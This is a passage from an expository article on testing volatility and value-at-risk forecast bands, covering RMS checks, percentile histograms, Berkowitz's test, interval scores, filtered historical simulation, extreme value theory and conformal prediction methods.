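| 20 | 4.6% | 7.7% | 26.5% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 4.8% | 19.0% |

While the 20-day window adjusts, the delay adds about two misses to the one we would expect anyway. EWMA has two or three extra misses in all, and the 250-day window has about 22, spread over a year. When volatility falls back to 1 percent, the bands at first extend four true standard deviations on each side, and misses almost disappear until the turbulent days have left the window. The result is a burst of misses followed by a long gap, the pattern that duration tests are designed to detect.

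A shorter window shrinks these clusters but makes the forecast noisier, so a window of about 20 days or EWMA with λ = 0.94 is a reasonable compromise for daily bands. The analyst should still list the dates of the misses and check how many came in the weeks after volatility rose. Two or three extra misses after each jump are normal for these methods, but if the extra misses continue for months, the forecast is adjusting too slowly.

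## Using the size of every error, not only the count of misses

The tests so far record only which band each return fell in. A return of 2.1 forecast standard deviations counts the same as one of 2.9, and a return of 0.1 the same as one of 0.9. Gelman preferred quantiles for smaller samples because of this loss of detail. We can calculate how much information a count loses about an error in scale.

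### How much a count loses

Suppose standardised returns are normal with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Then *s* is 1 if the forecasts have the right scale and 1.25 if they are 20 percent too low. An analyst who uses the size of all *n* returns can estimate *s* with a variance of about 1/(2*n*) when *s* is near 1, the same as for a moving standard deviation.

An analyst who knows only the share of returns beyond *k* forecast standard deviations has to work backwards from the formula for that share:

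$$p = 2\left[1-\Phi(k/s)\right]$$

Here Φ is the normal cumulative probability, and φ below is the normal density. Near *s* = 1, a small rise in *s* raises *p* by 2*k*φ(*k*) times as much. The observed share has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so the resulting estimate of *s* has that variance divided by the square of 2*k*φ(*k*). Dividing 1/(2*n*) by this gives the fraction of the information that the count keeps:

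$$\frac{2k^2\varphi(k)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

At two standard deviations, φ(2) is 0.0540 and *p* is 0.0455, so the fraction is 0.54.

| What the analyst uses | Information kept | Standard error of the scale, 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| Count beyond 1 | 54% | 6.1% |
| Count beyond 2 | 54% | 6.1% |
| Count beyond 3 | 13% | 12.3% |
| All three counts together | 85% | 4.8% |
| Size of every return | 100% | 4.5% |

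Counting misses beyond two standard deviations for a year gives about as much information on whether the volatility forecasts are too high or too low as 134 days of full returns. Counting misses beyond three standard deviations gives only as much as 33 days. The best single threshold is near 1.5 standard deviations, but even there the count keeps only 65 percent of the information in the full returns.

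### The root mean square of the standardised returns

The simplest check that uses every error is the root mean square, or RMS, of the standardised returns *z*:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t^2}$$

The root mean square (RMS) of the errors, each divided by its forecast standard deviation, should be near 1. An RMS of 1.2 means that the errors were 20 percent larger than forecast, so the forecasts should have been 1.2 times as large. For normal returns, the standard error of the RMS is about 1/√(2*n*), where *n* is the number of days. A correct forecast therefore gives an RMS between 0.91 and 1.09 in 95 percent of 250-day years.

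If the volatility forecasts are 10 percent too low, the RMS check rejects them in 67 percent of years, while the count of misses beyond two standard deviations rejects them in only 43 percent. Detecting the error nine times out of ten takes about 470 days of data with the RMS check and about 790 with the count.

Here is the calculation for ten days, with a forecast mean of zero. The last column gives each return's percentile in that day's forecast normal distribution.

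| Day | Forecast standard deviation | Return | *z* | *z*² | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | +0.4% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 69 |
| 2 | 0.8% | −1.2% | −1.5 | 2.25 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.0% | +0.3% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 62 |
| 4 | 1.0% | −0.9% | −0.9 | 0.81 | 18 |
| 5 | 1.0% | +1.4% | 1.4 | 1.96 | 92 |
| 6 | 1.0% | −0.2% | −0.2 | 0.04 | 42 |
| 7 | 1.0% | +2.5% | 2.5 | 6.25 | 99 |
| 8 | 1.5% | −1.8% | −1.2 | 1.44 | 12 |
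| 9 | 1.5% | +0.9% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 73 |
| 10 | 1.5% | −2.4% | −1.6 | 2.56 | 5 |

The squares add up to 16.01, so the RMS is √1.601, or 1.27. Ten forecasts are too few to conclude much. The standard error is 0.22, and a correct normal forecast would give an RMS at least this high about one time in ten.

Day 7 alone supplies 39 percent of the sum. Without it, the RMS would be 1.04. One large return can still raise the RMS substantially in a long record. If 249 days have an average square of 1 and the remaining day has a return of ten standard deviations, the RMS for the year is 1.18, well outside the normal range. The same day adds only one to a count of misses. An analyst should therefore calculate the RMS with and without the largest return.

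Fat tails also make the RMS less precise. With a kurtosis of 6, its standard error over 250 days rises from 4.5 to 7.1 percent. For a t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, which has that kurtosis, the count at one standard deviation is slightly more precise, with a standard error of 6.5 percent. But to use the count, the analyst has to know that 73 percent of returns should fall inside the band, whereas the RMS should be 1 for any distribution with a finite variance.

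The average absolute value of *z*, multiplied by √(π/2), or about 1.25, is less sensitive to outliers. For normal returns it keeps 88 percent of the information about scale, and the return of ten standard deviations would raise it only to about 1.05. But the factor of 1.25 assumes normal returns. If returns follow a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a correct forecast scores 0.89 and looks too high.

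### Percentiles instead of standard deviations

The RMS is a single number, so it cannot separate a wrong scale from a few extreme returns. For that, the analyst can convert each return to its percentile in the distribution forecast for that day. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform:

$$p_t = F_t(r_t)$$

*F* is the forecast cumulative distribution for day *t*. If *F* is right, the return has a 10 percent chance of falling below the forecast's tenth percentile, another 10 percent chance of falling between the tenth and the twentieth, and so on. A histogram of the percentiles at which the returns fell should therefore be flat, whatever the shape of *F* and however much it changes from day to day.

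Gordy and McNeil point out that a day's percentile shows, for every possible level of VaR, whether the return was a miss. Since 2013, American banks have had to report this percentile to regulators for each trading day. Before that, they reported only misses at the 99 percent level.

Each kind of error distorts the histogram differently. The table shows the share of returns that would fall in each percentile range if the forecast were normal. The skewed returns have a skewness of −0.35, the same as the S&P 500 returns discussed earlier.

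| True returns | Lowest 1 | 1–10 | 10–30 | 30–70 | 70–90 | 90–99 | Top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast correct | 1.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Forecast 20 percent too low | 3.1% | 12.1% | 18.5% | 32.5% | 18.5% | 12.1% | 3.1% |
| Forecast 20 percent too high | 0.3% | 5.9% | 20.3% | 47.1% | 20.3% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Fat tails, t with 4 degrees of freedom | 1.5% | 5.7% | 17.8% | 50.0% | 17.8% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
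| Skewed towards losses | 1.7% | 8.8% | 18.0% | 40.0% | 22.3% | 8.8% | 0.4% |

The histogram is U-shaped when volatility forecasts are too low and has a hump in the middle when they are too high. Fat tails also produce a hump, but with extra returns at the two extremes and too few between the hump and the extremes. Skewness makes the two ends of the histogram unequal.

In a histogram with ten equal bars, only 7.2 percent of the fat-tailed returns would fall in each outer bar, so the histogram would look just like one from a volatility forecast that is too high. The excess of extreme returns appears only in the outermost percentile or two, and a year of data is too little to detect it because each of those percentiles should contain only two or three returns. Even the bars of a ten-bar histogram are noisy over 250 days. Each should hold 25 returns, but anything from 16 to 34 is normal, and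 in roughly a third of years at least one bar falls outside that range even when the forecast is correct.

### Flat, and independent over time

A flat histogram shows that the forecast is right on average. The percentiles should also be independent of one another. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved that a sequence of correct forecasts produces percentiles with both properties, and proposed checking each property separately with graphs. They thought a formal test of flatness was of little use alone, because a forecaster could not tell from a rejection what was wrong.

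The size of returns persists but their direction does not, so changes in volatility that the forecast misses may create dependence only in the percentiles' distance from the middle. Diebold and colleagues therefore also calculate the autocorrelations of the squared, cubed and fourth-power deviations of the percentiles from their mean. Gordy and McNeil use |2*p* − 1|, which is 0 at the median and 1 at either extreme.

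Diebold and colleagues tried the method on 8,000 simulated days from a GARCH model with fat-tailed shocks. They estimated each model on the first half and tested four forecasts on the second:

- An unchanging normal distribution gave a "butterfly" histogram, with a bump in the middle and a wing at each end. The squared deviations were strongly autocorrelated.
- An unchanging distribution with the shape of the first 4,000 returns gave an almost perfectly flat histogram, but the autocorrelation remained.
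- A GARCH model with normal shocks removed the autocorrelation and left a fainter butterfly.
- A GARCH model with fat-tailed shocks passed both checks.

Like the constant band in the earlier example, the second forecast ignores changes in volatility, yet it would pass a coverage test at every level.

They then found the same pattern in daily S&P 500 returns, estimating the models on 1962 to 1978 and testing them on 4,298 days from 1979 to 1995. A forecast that used the same normal distribution every day failed both checks. GARCH with normal shocks removed the signs of neglected volatility but left a slight butterfly shape in the histogram. Fat-tailed shocks flattened the histogram a little more.

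### Berkowitz's test

Graphs leave the analyst to judge how uneven is too uneven. Berkowitz (2001), in *Testing Density Forecasts, With Applications to Risk Management*, offered a formal test for samples as small as 100. It converts each percentile into the number of standard deviations at which a normal distribution has that percentile:

$$z_t = \Phi^{-1}(p_t)$$

For a normal forecast this simply returns the standardised return. For any other forecast, it produces values that should be standard normal if the forecast is right. The test then fits a model in which each value may depend on the one before,

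$$z_t - m = \rho\,(z_{t-1}-m) + \varepsilon_t$$

and checks jointly whether *m* and ρ are zero and the variance of ε is 1. The likelihood-ratio statistic has a 5 percent threshold of 7.81.

An earlier draft, *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models* (1999), compares this test with counts of misses on simulated option portfolios. In one of the wrong models, an option's value moved in proportion to the share price. With 100 observations, Berkowitz's test rejected that model 88 percent of the time, while the count of misses never rejected it for either a 95 or a 99 percent VaR.

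The contrast is probably larger than usual, because treating an option's value as proportional to the share price overstates the holder's losses. This model should therefore produce too few misses, which a count over 100 days can hardly detect. Berkowitz's test also rejected the correct model somewhat too often, in 7 percent of samples of 100 and 10 percent of samples of 250, instead of the intended 5 percent. A model that ignored changes in volatility was harder to detect. With 250 observations, Berkowitz's test rejected it about 46 percent of the time, compared with 6 or 7 percent for tests based on misses of a 99 percent VaR.

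The basic test checks only the mean, the variance and the correlation between one day's value and the next. Fat-tailed values with a variance of 1 can therefore pass, as can values from a forecast that ignores volatility clustering. To address this, Berkowitz added a version that uses the size of losses beyond the VaR and treats all other days alike, though it too needs more than a VaR figure. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, the paper that introduced the duration test, notes that Berkowitz's methods have more power than tests based on misses but require details of the tail that are often unavailable.

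### The paper Gelman recommended

Gelman referred the analyst to Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*. The paper is about finding programming errors in software that estimates Bayesian models. These models start with a prior distribution for an unknown parameter and use data to update it to a posterior distribution.

Cook and colleagues draw a parameter from the prior, simulate data with that parameter, and give the data to the software. They then find the percentile of the true parameter in the posterior distribution that the software produces. After many repetitions, these percentiles should be uniform. To test this, they convert them to normal values, as Berkowitz does, and add up the squares:

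$$X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_i)\right]^2$$

If the software is correct, the sum of the squared values follows a chi-squared distribution with *N* degrees of freedom. Squaring helps because faulty software often gives a U-shaped histogram, whose average can be exactly right. In one example, 20 repetitions were enough to expose an error in a formula.

An analyst can apply the same calculation to returns by replacing the true parameter with the day's return and the posterior with the forecast distribution. For a normal forecast, *X*² is then *N* times the square of the RMS, which is 16.01 in the ten-day example. Cook and colleagues mention interval coverage as a special case of their method that checks only whether each percentile lies between, say, 2.5 and 97.5.

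*better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, explains that the original method's result holds only if the percentiles are exact, whereas Bayesian software usually produces a sample from the posterior. Talts and colleagues (2018) published a corrected version, simulation-based calibration. The problem does not arise for a normal or t forecast, which has an exact formula, but it does if the forecast distribution is a list of the past 250 returns. A new return from the same distribution falls outside the list with probability 2/251, or about twice a year. Its percentile is then 0 or 100, and the corresponding normal value is infinite.

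### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates this with a simulation. Each day a number μ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and forecasts that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Two others know μ but add errors to their forecasts. After 10,000 days, all four have essentially flat histograms.

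The climatological forecaster's 95 percent band is 5.5 units wide every day, while the ideal forecaster's is 3.9. Gneiting and colleagues use "sharpness" to mean how concentrated the forecast distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. They prefer the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated, because anyone can issue narrow bands and sharpness has no value without calibration.

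To compare two bands that differ in both respects, the forecaster needs a score that combines them. The statistician Robert Winkler proposed one in 1972, now usually called the interval score. For a band from *l* to *u* that should miss with probability α, and a return *r*, it is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-r,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(r-u,\,0)$$

The score is the width of the band plus, when the return falls outside it, 2/α times the size of the miss. A lower score is better. For a 95 percent band, α is 0.05, so 2/α is 40. If the band runs from −2 to +2 percent and the return is −2.1 percent, the score is 4 + 40 × 0.1, or 8, so a miss of a tenth of a percentage point adds as much to the score as the whole width of the band.

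The factor 2/α ensures that forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the limits they believe are correct. For a 95 percent band, the factor is 40. Raising the upper limit slightly adds the amount of the increase to the score every day, but subtracts 40 times that amount on each day when the return exceeds the limit. The two effects balance when the return exceeds the limit on one day in 40, or 2.5 percent of days, which is the correct rate for the upper limit of a 95 percent band. The expected QLIKE loss is likewise lowest when the variance forecast is correct.

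The next table shows scores for the earlier market, where the standard deviation is 0.5 percent on half the days and 1.5 percent on the rest. Widths, penalties and scores are daily averages in percentage points.

| Band | Coverage | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, ±2.47% | 95% | 4.94 | 1.25 | 6.19 |
| ±1.96 true standard deviations | 95% | 3.92 | 0.76 | 4.68 |
| Same, but 20 percent too narrow | 88% | 3.14 | 2.00 | 5.14 |

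The first two bands have the same coverage, but the one that follows volatility is narrower on average and misses by less than the constant band. Even the third band, which any coverage test on a long sample would reject, scores better than the constant band with its perfect coverage.

### Finance chiefs' forecasts of the stock market

All of these checks work equally well on forecasts that people make by judgment. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, analysed a quarterly survey in which companies' chief financial officers forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year. Each officer gives an expected return, a low figure that in their view the actual return has a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80 percent band.

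The 14,800 forecasts averaged 5.0 percent, which matched the actual average return, but their bands were far too narrow. The bands averaged 14.3 percentage points from end to end, while a normal distribution with the historical standard deviation of 17.1 percent would give a band of 43.8 points. The tenth and ninetieth percentiles of actual one-year returns since 1950 are 40.6 points apart, and only 3.5 percent of the responses had a band that wide.

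The actual return fell inside the finance chiefs' 80 percent bands only 31.5 percent of the time. Those bands imply a standard deviation of 5.5 percent, about a third of the historical figure. If returns were normally distributed, bands that narrow would contain 32 percent of them, so their width is enough to explain the low coverage.

The hit rate is less certain than it would be with 14,800 independent forecasts. Everyone was forecasting the same index, and the one-year periods overlapped from quarter to quarter, so the survey covers only about 16 separate years. In the first quarter of 2008, all 280 respondents missed. The comparison of widths is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how those particular years turned out.

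The finance chiefs learned little from their mistakes. Boutros and colleagues had 4,643 cases in which someone forecast again after learning the result of an earlier forecast. Those who missed had started with bands averaging 12.3 points and widened them by about 2 points. At that rate, it would take more than 14 misses in a row to reach 40.6 points. Respondents widened their bands by 3 points after their first miss and had stopped widening them by the ninth. The quarter who were worst calibrated at the start widened theirs by 3 percent after a miss, compared with 24 percent for the best calibrated.

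Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which people update their beliefs rationally but start out far too sure of them. Some of the widening may not be learning, though, because people are more likely to miss when they happen to give an unusually narrow band, and their next band would tend to be wider anyway.

### Checking a few personal forecasts

Most people make too few numerical forecasts to learn much from counting misses. *Use Normal Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the RMS check for them. The forecaster states a mean and a standard deviation for each quantity, divides each error by the stated standard deviation, and calculates the RMS of the results. If it is 1.5, the forecaster should make future standard deviations 1.5 times as large as they would otherwise have been.

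The post has two examples. Its writer forecast that Joe Biden would get 54 percent of the vote in 2020, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and Biden got about 52. The other forecast was 15,000 Covid deaths in Denmark by 2022, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and the outcome was 3,200. The standardised errors are −0.67 and −2.36, which give

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44+5.57}{2}} = 1.73$$

The writer concludes that, if these were the only two forecasts, future bands should be 73 percent wider. Judging the calibration of yes-or-no forecasts, such as a 91 percent chance that Biden wins the popular vote, would take far more outcomes.

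Several commenters objected to the normal distribution. One pointed out that Biden might have died before the election, which had perhaps a 1 to 5 percent probability but was practically impossible under the forecast. Others recommended distributions with fatter tails, or forecasting the logarithm of quantities that can grow exponentially, such as epidemic deaths. Another commenter noted that the method treats a wrong mean as a standard deviation that is too small. The writer accepted this because someone who keeps getting the mean wrong should give wider bands.

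The most persistent critic, SimonM, thought that two forecasts could not justify a correction as precise as 1.73. If the errors are normal, a 95 percent confidence interval for the correction factor runs from 0.9 to 10.9, which supports the objection. The writer had also picked the Danish forecast as an example of a terrible prediction, which biases the result upwards. SimonM also doubted that errors in election and epidemic forecasts arise in similar enough ways for one correction factor to suit both.

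SimonM preferred to convert each outcome to a percentile, as the forecasting site Metaculus does, and look for a pattern. The writer replied that the RMS needs less data if the forecasts are roughly normal. Their disagreement was partly about presentation, because converting an error to a percentile loses no information. How the forecaster then summarises the percentiles does matter. A histogram of ten or twenty percentiles is too sparse to read, but the forecaster can convert them to normal values and calculate their RMS, the statistic Cook and colleagues use. The post recommends the same conversion for forecasts that are not normal.

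Twenty independent forecasts are enough to find a large error, although SimonM also advised anyone with about 20 forecasts a year to skip the mathematics and review each one in hindsight. Over 20 forecasts, a well-calibrated person's RMS should lie between 0.69 and 1.31, and someone whose standard deviations are half the correct size would fall outside that range 99 percent of the time. Five independent forecasts would have a 93 percent chance of revealing an error as large as the finance chiefs'.

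## Bands that do not assume a normal distribution

Standardised returns still have some fat tails and skewness even when the volatility forecast is good, so they fall outside bands of three standard deviations more often than a normal distribution implies. The forecaster can keep the volatility forecast and change only the multiplier, which is the number of forecast standard deviations from the centre of the band to each edge. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a course text, treats volatility and tail shape as separate modelling decisions and says students should know which is wrong when a test fails.

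### Student-t and skewed-t multipliers

The smallest change is to replace the normal distribution with Student's t. The forecaster estimates the degrees of freedom ν from past standardised returns, or together with the parameters of a GARCH model. The limit that a return should fall below with probability *p* is then

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\nu-2}{\nu}}\;t_\nu^{-1}(p)$$

The square root rescales the t-distribution to a standard deviation of 1, and it is easy to forget. With 6 degrees of freedom, the 97.5th percentile is 2.45 before rescaling and 2.00 after. A forecaster who uses 2.45 as the multiplier instead of the correct 2.00 gets bands that cover 97.6 percent of returns rather than 95.

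| Distribution | 95% band | 99% band | 99.73% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.96 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.99 | 2.83 | 3.54 |
| Student-t, 6 degrees | 2.00 | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees | 1.96 | 3.26 | 4.68 |

Replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution barely changes a 95 percent band, but with 6 degrees of freedom it makes the widest band a third wider. That band's width also depends heavily on the number of degrees of freedom, which the forecaster has to estimate largely from a few extreme returns.

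A t-distribution is symmetric, so it can't correct a band when outcomes fall below it more often than above it. A skewed t-distribution adds a parameter for the asymmetry. In a simple version, the forecaster stretches the left half of the curve by some factor, shrinks the right half by the same factor, and shifts and rescales the result to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 6 degrees of freedom and a factor of 1/0.9, the skewness is −0.36, about what Drissi found for the S&P 500. The 95 percent band then runs from 2.11 standard deviations below the mean to 1.88 above it.

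### Filtered historical simulation

A forecaster can read the distribution's percentiles from past returns instead of choosing a formula for it. Ordinary historical simulation does this with raw returns and reacts very slowly to changes in volatility. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, gives the crash of October 1987 as an example. A 99 percent VaR from 250 days is the third-lowest return. The crash became the lowest return, and the previous second-lowest became the third-lowest. It was nearly the same size as the previous third-lowest, so the VaR hardly changed the day after the crash.

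Giovanni Barone-Adesi, Kostas Giannopoulos and Les Vosper published a remedy in 1999, called filtered historical simulation. It has four steps:

1. For each past day, calculate the volatility forecast with GARCH or EWMA.
2. Divide each past return by its forecast.
3. Find the percentiles of these standardised returns.
4. Multiply the percentiles by the latest volatility forecast.

The version in *Deep Generative Modeling for Financial Time Series with Application in VaR* (2024) uses the latest 251 days. Nine are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the mean is zero and the forecast standard deviation for tomorrow is 2 percent:

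| Day | Forecast standard deviation | Return | Standardised return | Rescaled to 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.6% | −1.2 | −2.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | +0.2% | +0.4 | +0.8% |
| 3 | 0.5% | +0.7% | +1.4 | +2.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | −0.1% | −0.2 | −0.4% |
| 5 | 1.0% | −2.1% | −2.1 | −4.2% |
| 6 | 1.0% | +0.9% | +0.9 | +1.8% |
| 7 | 1.0% | −0.5% | −0.5 | −1.0% |
| 8 | 1.5% | +2.4% | +1.6 | +3.2% |
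| 9 | 1.5% | +0.3% | +0.2 | +0.4% |

The nine standardised returns divide the number line into ten intervals, including the two beyond the lowest and highest values. If standardised returns are independent draws from one distribution, the next one is equally likely to fall in any of the ten. A band from the lowest value to the highest spans eight of them, so it should contain the next value 80 percent of the time. Multiplied by tomorrow's volatility forecast, the band runs from −4.2 to +3.2 percent. If that forecast were 0.5 percent, the band would run from −1.05 to +0.8 percent. Ordinary historical simulation would give −2.1 to +2.4 percent in both cases.

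The band is asymmetric because the data are, so the forecaster needs no separate parameter for skewness. But the method still depends on the volatility model. *On the modeling assumptions of Historical Simulation for Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows that historical simulation and its filtered version are both special cases of volatility scaling, and calls the idea that historical simulation is model-free an illusion. It recommends testing the standardised returns for remaining dependence and changing variance. If large standardised returns still cluster, the volatility forecast is wrong and its past errors are a poor guide to tomorrow's.

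The method's other weakness is that past data contain few extremes. Among 500 standardised returns, about 12 lie below the 2.5th percentile, which is enough for a rough estimate. A 99.73 percent band needs the 0.135th percentile, and fewer than one of the 500 returns should lie below that.

Pritsker found that the shortage of past standardised returns matters more over ten days. To forecast that far ahead, the forecaster draws a past standardised return at random, multiplies it by tomorrow's volatility forecast, feeds the simulated return into the GARCH equation to get the next day's forecast, and repeats this to the tenth day. Thousands of such paths give a distribution of ten-day returns. Pritsker tested this on simulated exchange rates using the true GARCH parameters, so the only real limitation was having just two years of standardised returns to draw from. The 99 percent VaR was too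 low about two-thirds of the time, by 10 percent on average, and too high 28 percent of the time, by about 9 percent.

No simulated day can have a shock more extreme than the worst or best of the 500, but about 4 percent of real ten-day periods would contain one. Volatility would also rise after such a shock, so these periods matter a great deal for the worst 1 percent of outcomes. Pritsker called the results preliminary because they covered only two sets of starting volatilities. A longer history would supply more extreme shocks, but for a portfolio it would also depend more heavily on the assumption that correlations between assets never change, because each simulated day reuses all assets' shocks from the same past day. Pritsker found that most correlations between exchange rates had changed over 13 years.

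### Extreme value theory for the tail

To go beyond the worst return in the data, the forecaster has to assume something about the tail. Extreme value theory says that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey combined this with GARCH in 2000. They standardise returns as in filtered historical simulation, then fit the Pareto curve only to the largest standardised losses. Suppose *N* of *n* standardised losses exceed the threshold *u*. The loss that should be exceeded with probability *p* is then

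$$z_p = u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{n}{N}\,p\right)^{-\xi}-1\right]$$

standard deviations. The scale β describes how far losses typically go beyond the threshold. The shape ξ describes how slowly extreme losses become rarer, and for a power-law tail it is 1 divided by the tail exponent.

Suppose 50 of 500 standardised losses exceed 1.2, and the fitted values are β = 0.55 and ξ = 0.1. The loss exceeded with a probability of 1 percent is then 2.6 standard deviations, and the one exceeded with a probability of 0.1 percent is 4.4. We cannot estimate the second figure from the raw data alone, because 0.1 percent of 500 is less than one observation.

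The weak point is the estimate of ξ, which with 50 losses has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√50, or 0.16. If ξ is 0.26 and β is unchanged, the 1 percent loss rises only to 2.9 standard deviations, but the 0.1 percent loss rises to 6.1. A lower threshold would add losses, but some would be ordinary ones that the Pareto curve may not fit.

These filtered methods did best in an early large comparison. In 2006 Keith Kuester, Stefan Mittnik and Marc Paolella tested one-day VaR forecasts on more than thirty years of daily Nasdaq Composite returns. Most methods did badly. The best method overall combined a fat-tailed GARCH model with extreme value theory, and a version of filtered historical simulation was a close second. The comparison covered a single index and predates conformal methods for changing markets.

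### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of returns, and it works with any forecasting method, including a bad one. The forecaster measures how far the method's recent forecasts were off and sets the band's width accordingly. With a volatility forecast, the size of an error, or its score, can be the absolute standardised return. If the forecaster has *m* recent scores and wants a miss rate of α, the multiplier is the *k*-th smallest score, where

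$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 scores and a 95 percent target, *k* is 58. The next score can take any of 61 ranks among the old ones. If all ranks are equally likely, the chance that it is no larger than the 58th smallest is at least 58/61, or 95.1 percent. This guarantee is exact even with little data, and it holds however poor the forecasting method is. A poor method gets large scores and therefore wide bands.

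The ranks are equally likely if the scores are exchangeable, which means that every order of the same scores is equally probable. Returns are not exchangeable when volatility clusters, because shuffling a year of them would scatter the turbulent days and produce a far less probable record. When a turbulent stretch follows a calm one, the next score is likely to rank near the top, so the guarantee fails when volatility rises. If the scores come from normal returns and volatility then doubles but the forecast does not change, a 95 percent band contains only 67 percent of returns. Dividing returns by a forecast that follows volatility makes the scores more nearly exchangeable, but forecasts always lag somewhat.

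The band adjusts slowly because it depends on the 58th smallest of 60 scores, which is the third largest. A single extreme return barely changes that score, just as the 1987 crash barely changed Pritsker's VaR.

*Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026) explains that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of distances, each measuring how much the distribution of the data would change if the newest observation swapped places with an older one. This bound is reassuring if the market changes slowly, but a forecaster cannot calculate it because the true distributions are unknown. The paper's method gives more weight to past days when the market was in a state similar to its current one, so that the band can widen before any misses occur. The method has no guarantee against arbitrary changes in the market.

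### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the band after every result. They keep the target miss rate α fixed but build each day's band for a working rate α*ₜ*, which they update by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next band, while each day without a miss raises the rate slightly and narrows the band. With a target of 5 percent and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate from 5 to 4.525 percent, and each day without one adds 0.025 points. It takes 19 such days to offset the drop from one miss, so the rate stays level on average only if one day in twenty is a miss.

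The method's long-run guarantee follows from this. If the working rate falls below zero, the rule sets an infinitely wide band. That band cannot miss, so the rate has to rise again. Above 1 the band is empty, so it always misses and the rate has to fall. The rate therefore never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ, while its total change over *T* days is γ times the difference between the expected and actual numbers of misses. After any *T* days,

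$$\left|\frac{\text{misses}}{T}-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

The proof assumes nothing about how returns behave, so the guarantee would hold through crashes and changes in regulation. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that it is still weaker than the ordinary conformal guarantee, because it applies only to average coverage over the whole series. With a starting rate of 5 percent and a step size of 0.005, the miss rate over *T* days is guaranteed to be within 191/*T* of the target. That is 19 percentage points after 1,000 days, and it takes 19,100 trading days, about 76 years, to fall to one point. In tests on data, the actual error is usually far smaller.

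A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the bands erratic. With a step size of 0.05, the bound falls to one percentage point after 2,000 days. But two misses in a row would lower the working rate from 5 percent to −4.5 percent, and the next 18 bands would be infinitely wide. These bands count as successes in the average, although they are useless to an investor.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on twelve shares with a step size of 0.005. They used a GARCH model to forecast each day's squared return and aimed for 90 percent coverage. They show in detail four shares for which a fixed working rate clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive method's coverage on these four stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, and it did well on the others too. But they measured coverage over 500 days at a time, so several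 bad weeks could go unnoticed.

Cai, Haugh and Li (2026), in *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, use adaptive conformal bands for the gains and losses of option portfolios in stress scenarios, such as a 3 percent fall in the S&P 500. They warn that such bands can have the right coverage on average and still miss too often in extreme scenarios, where losses may be largest. They therefore propose a second method that gives more weight to past days resembling the scenario and the current market.

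### A test on thirteen markets

Aich, Aich and Jain (2025), in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, compared conformal bands with the older methods on the same 1,448 dates, from January 2019 to May 2025. Their thirteen series covered four share indices, three cryptocurrencies, gold, oil, natural gas and three exchange rates. Every band had a coverage target of 95 percent.

Their own method, TCP, starts with a machine learning model that predicts the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the next return. The model's inputs include the last five returns and a 20-day moving standard deviation. Each day they train it on 192 returns, measure how far each of the next 60 returns fell outside its predictions, and move each edge of the band outward by the 58th smallest of these distances. A return between the two predictions counts as a distance of zero, so TCP never narrows the model's band.

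The table gives the results for the S&P 500, with coverage for gold in the last column. The interval score is the band's width plus a penalty for misses, and a lower score is better. A 95 percent band with equal tails should have about 36 misses at its lower edge.

| Method | Coverage | Average width, points | Interval score | Misses below | Coverage, Feb–Apr 2020 | Gold, Feb–Apr 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
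| TCP | 95.2% | 5.21 | 7.12 | 49 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| Adaptive conformal | 94.4% | 5.22 | 6.94 | 55 | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| GARCH, Student-t | 95.0% | 4.61 | 6.14 | 56 | 94.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered historical simulation | 94.7% | 4.49 | 5.99 | 36 | 94.5% | 80.0% |
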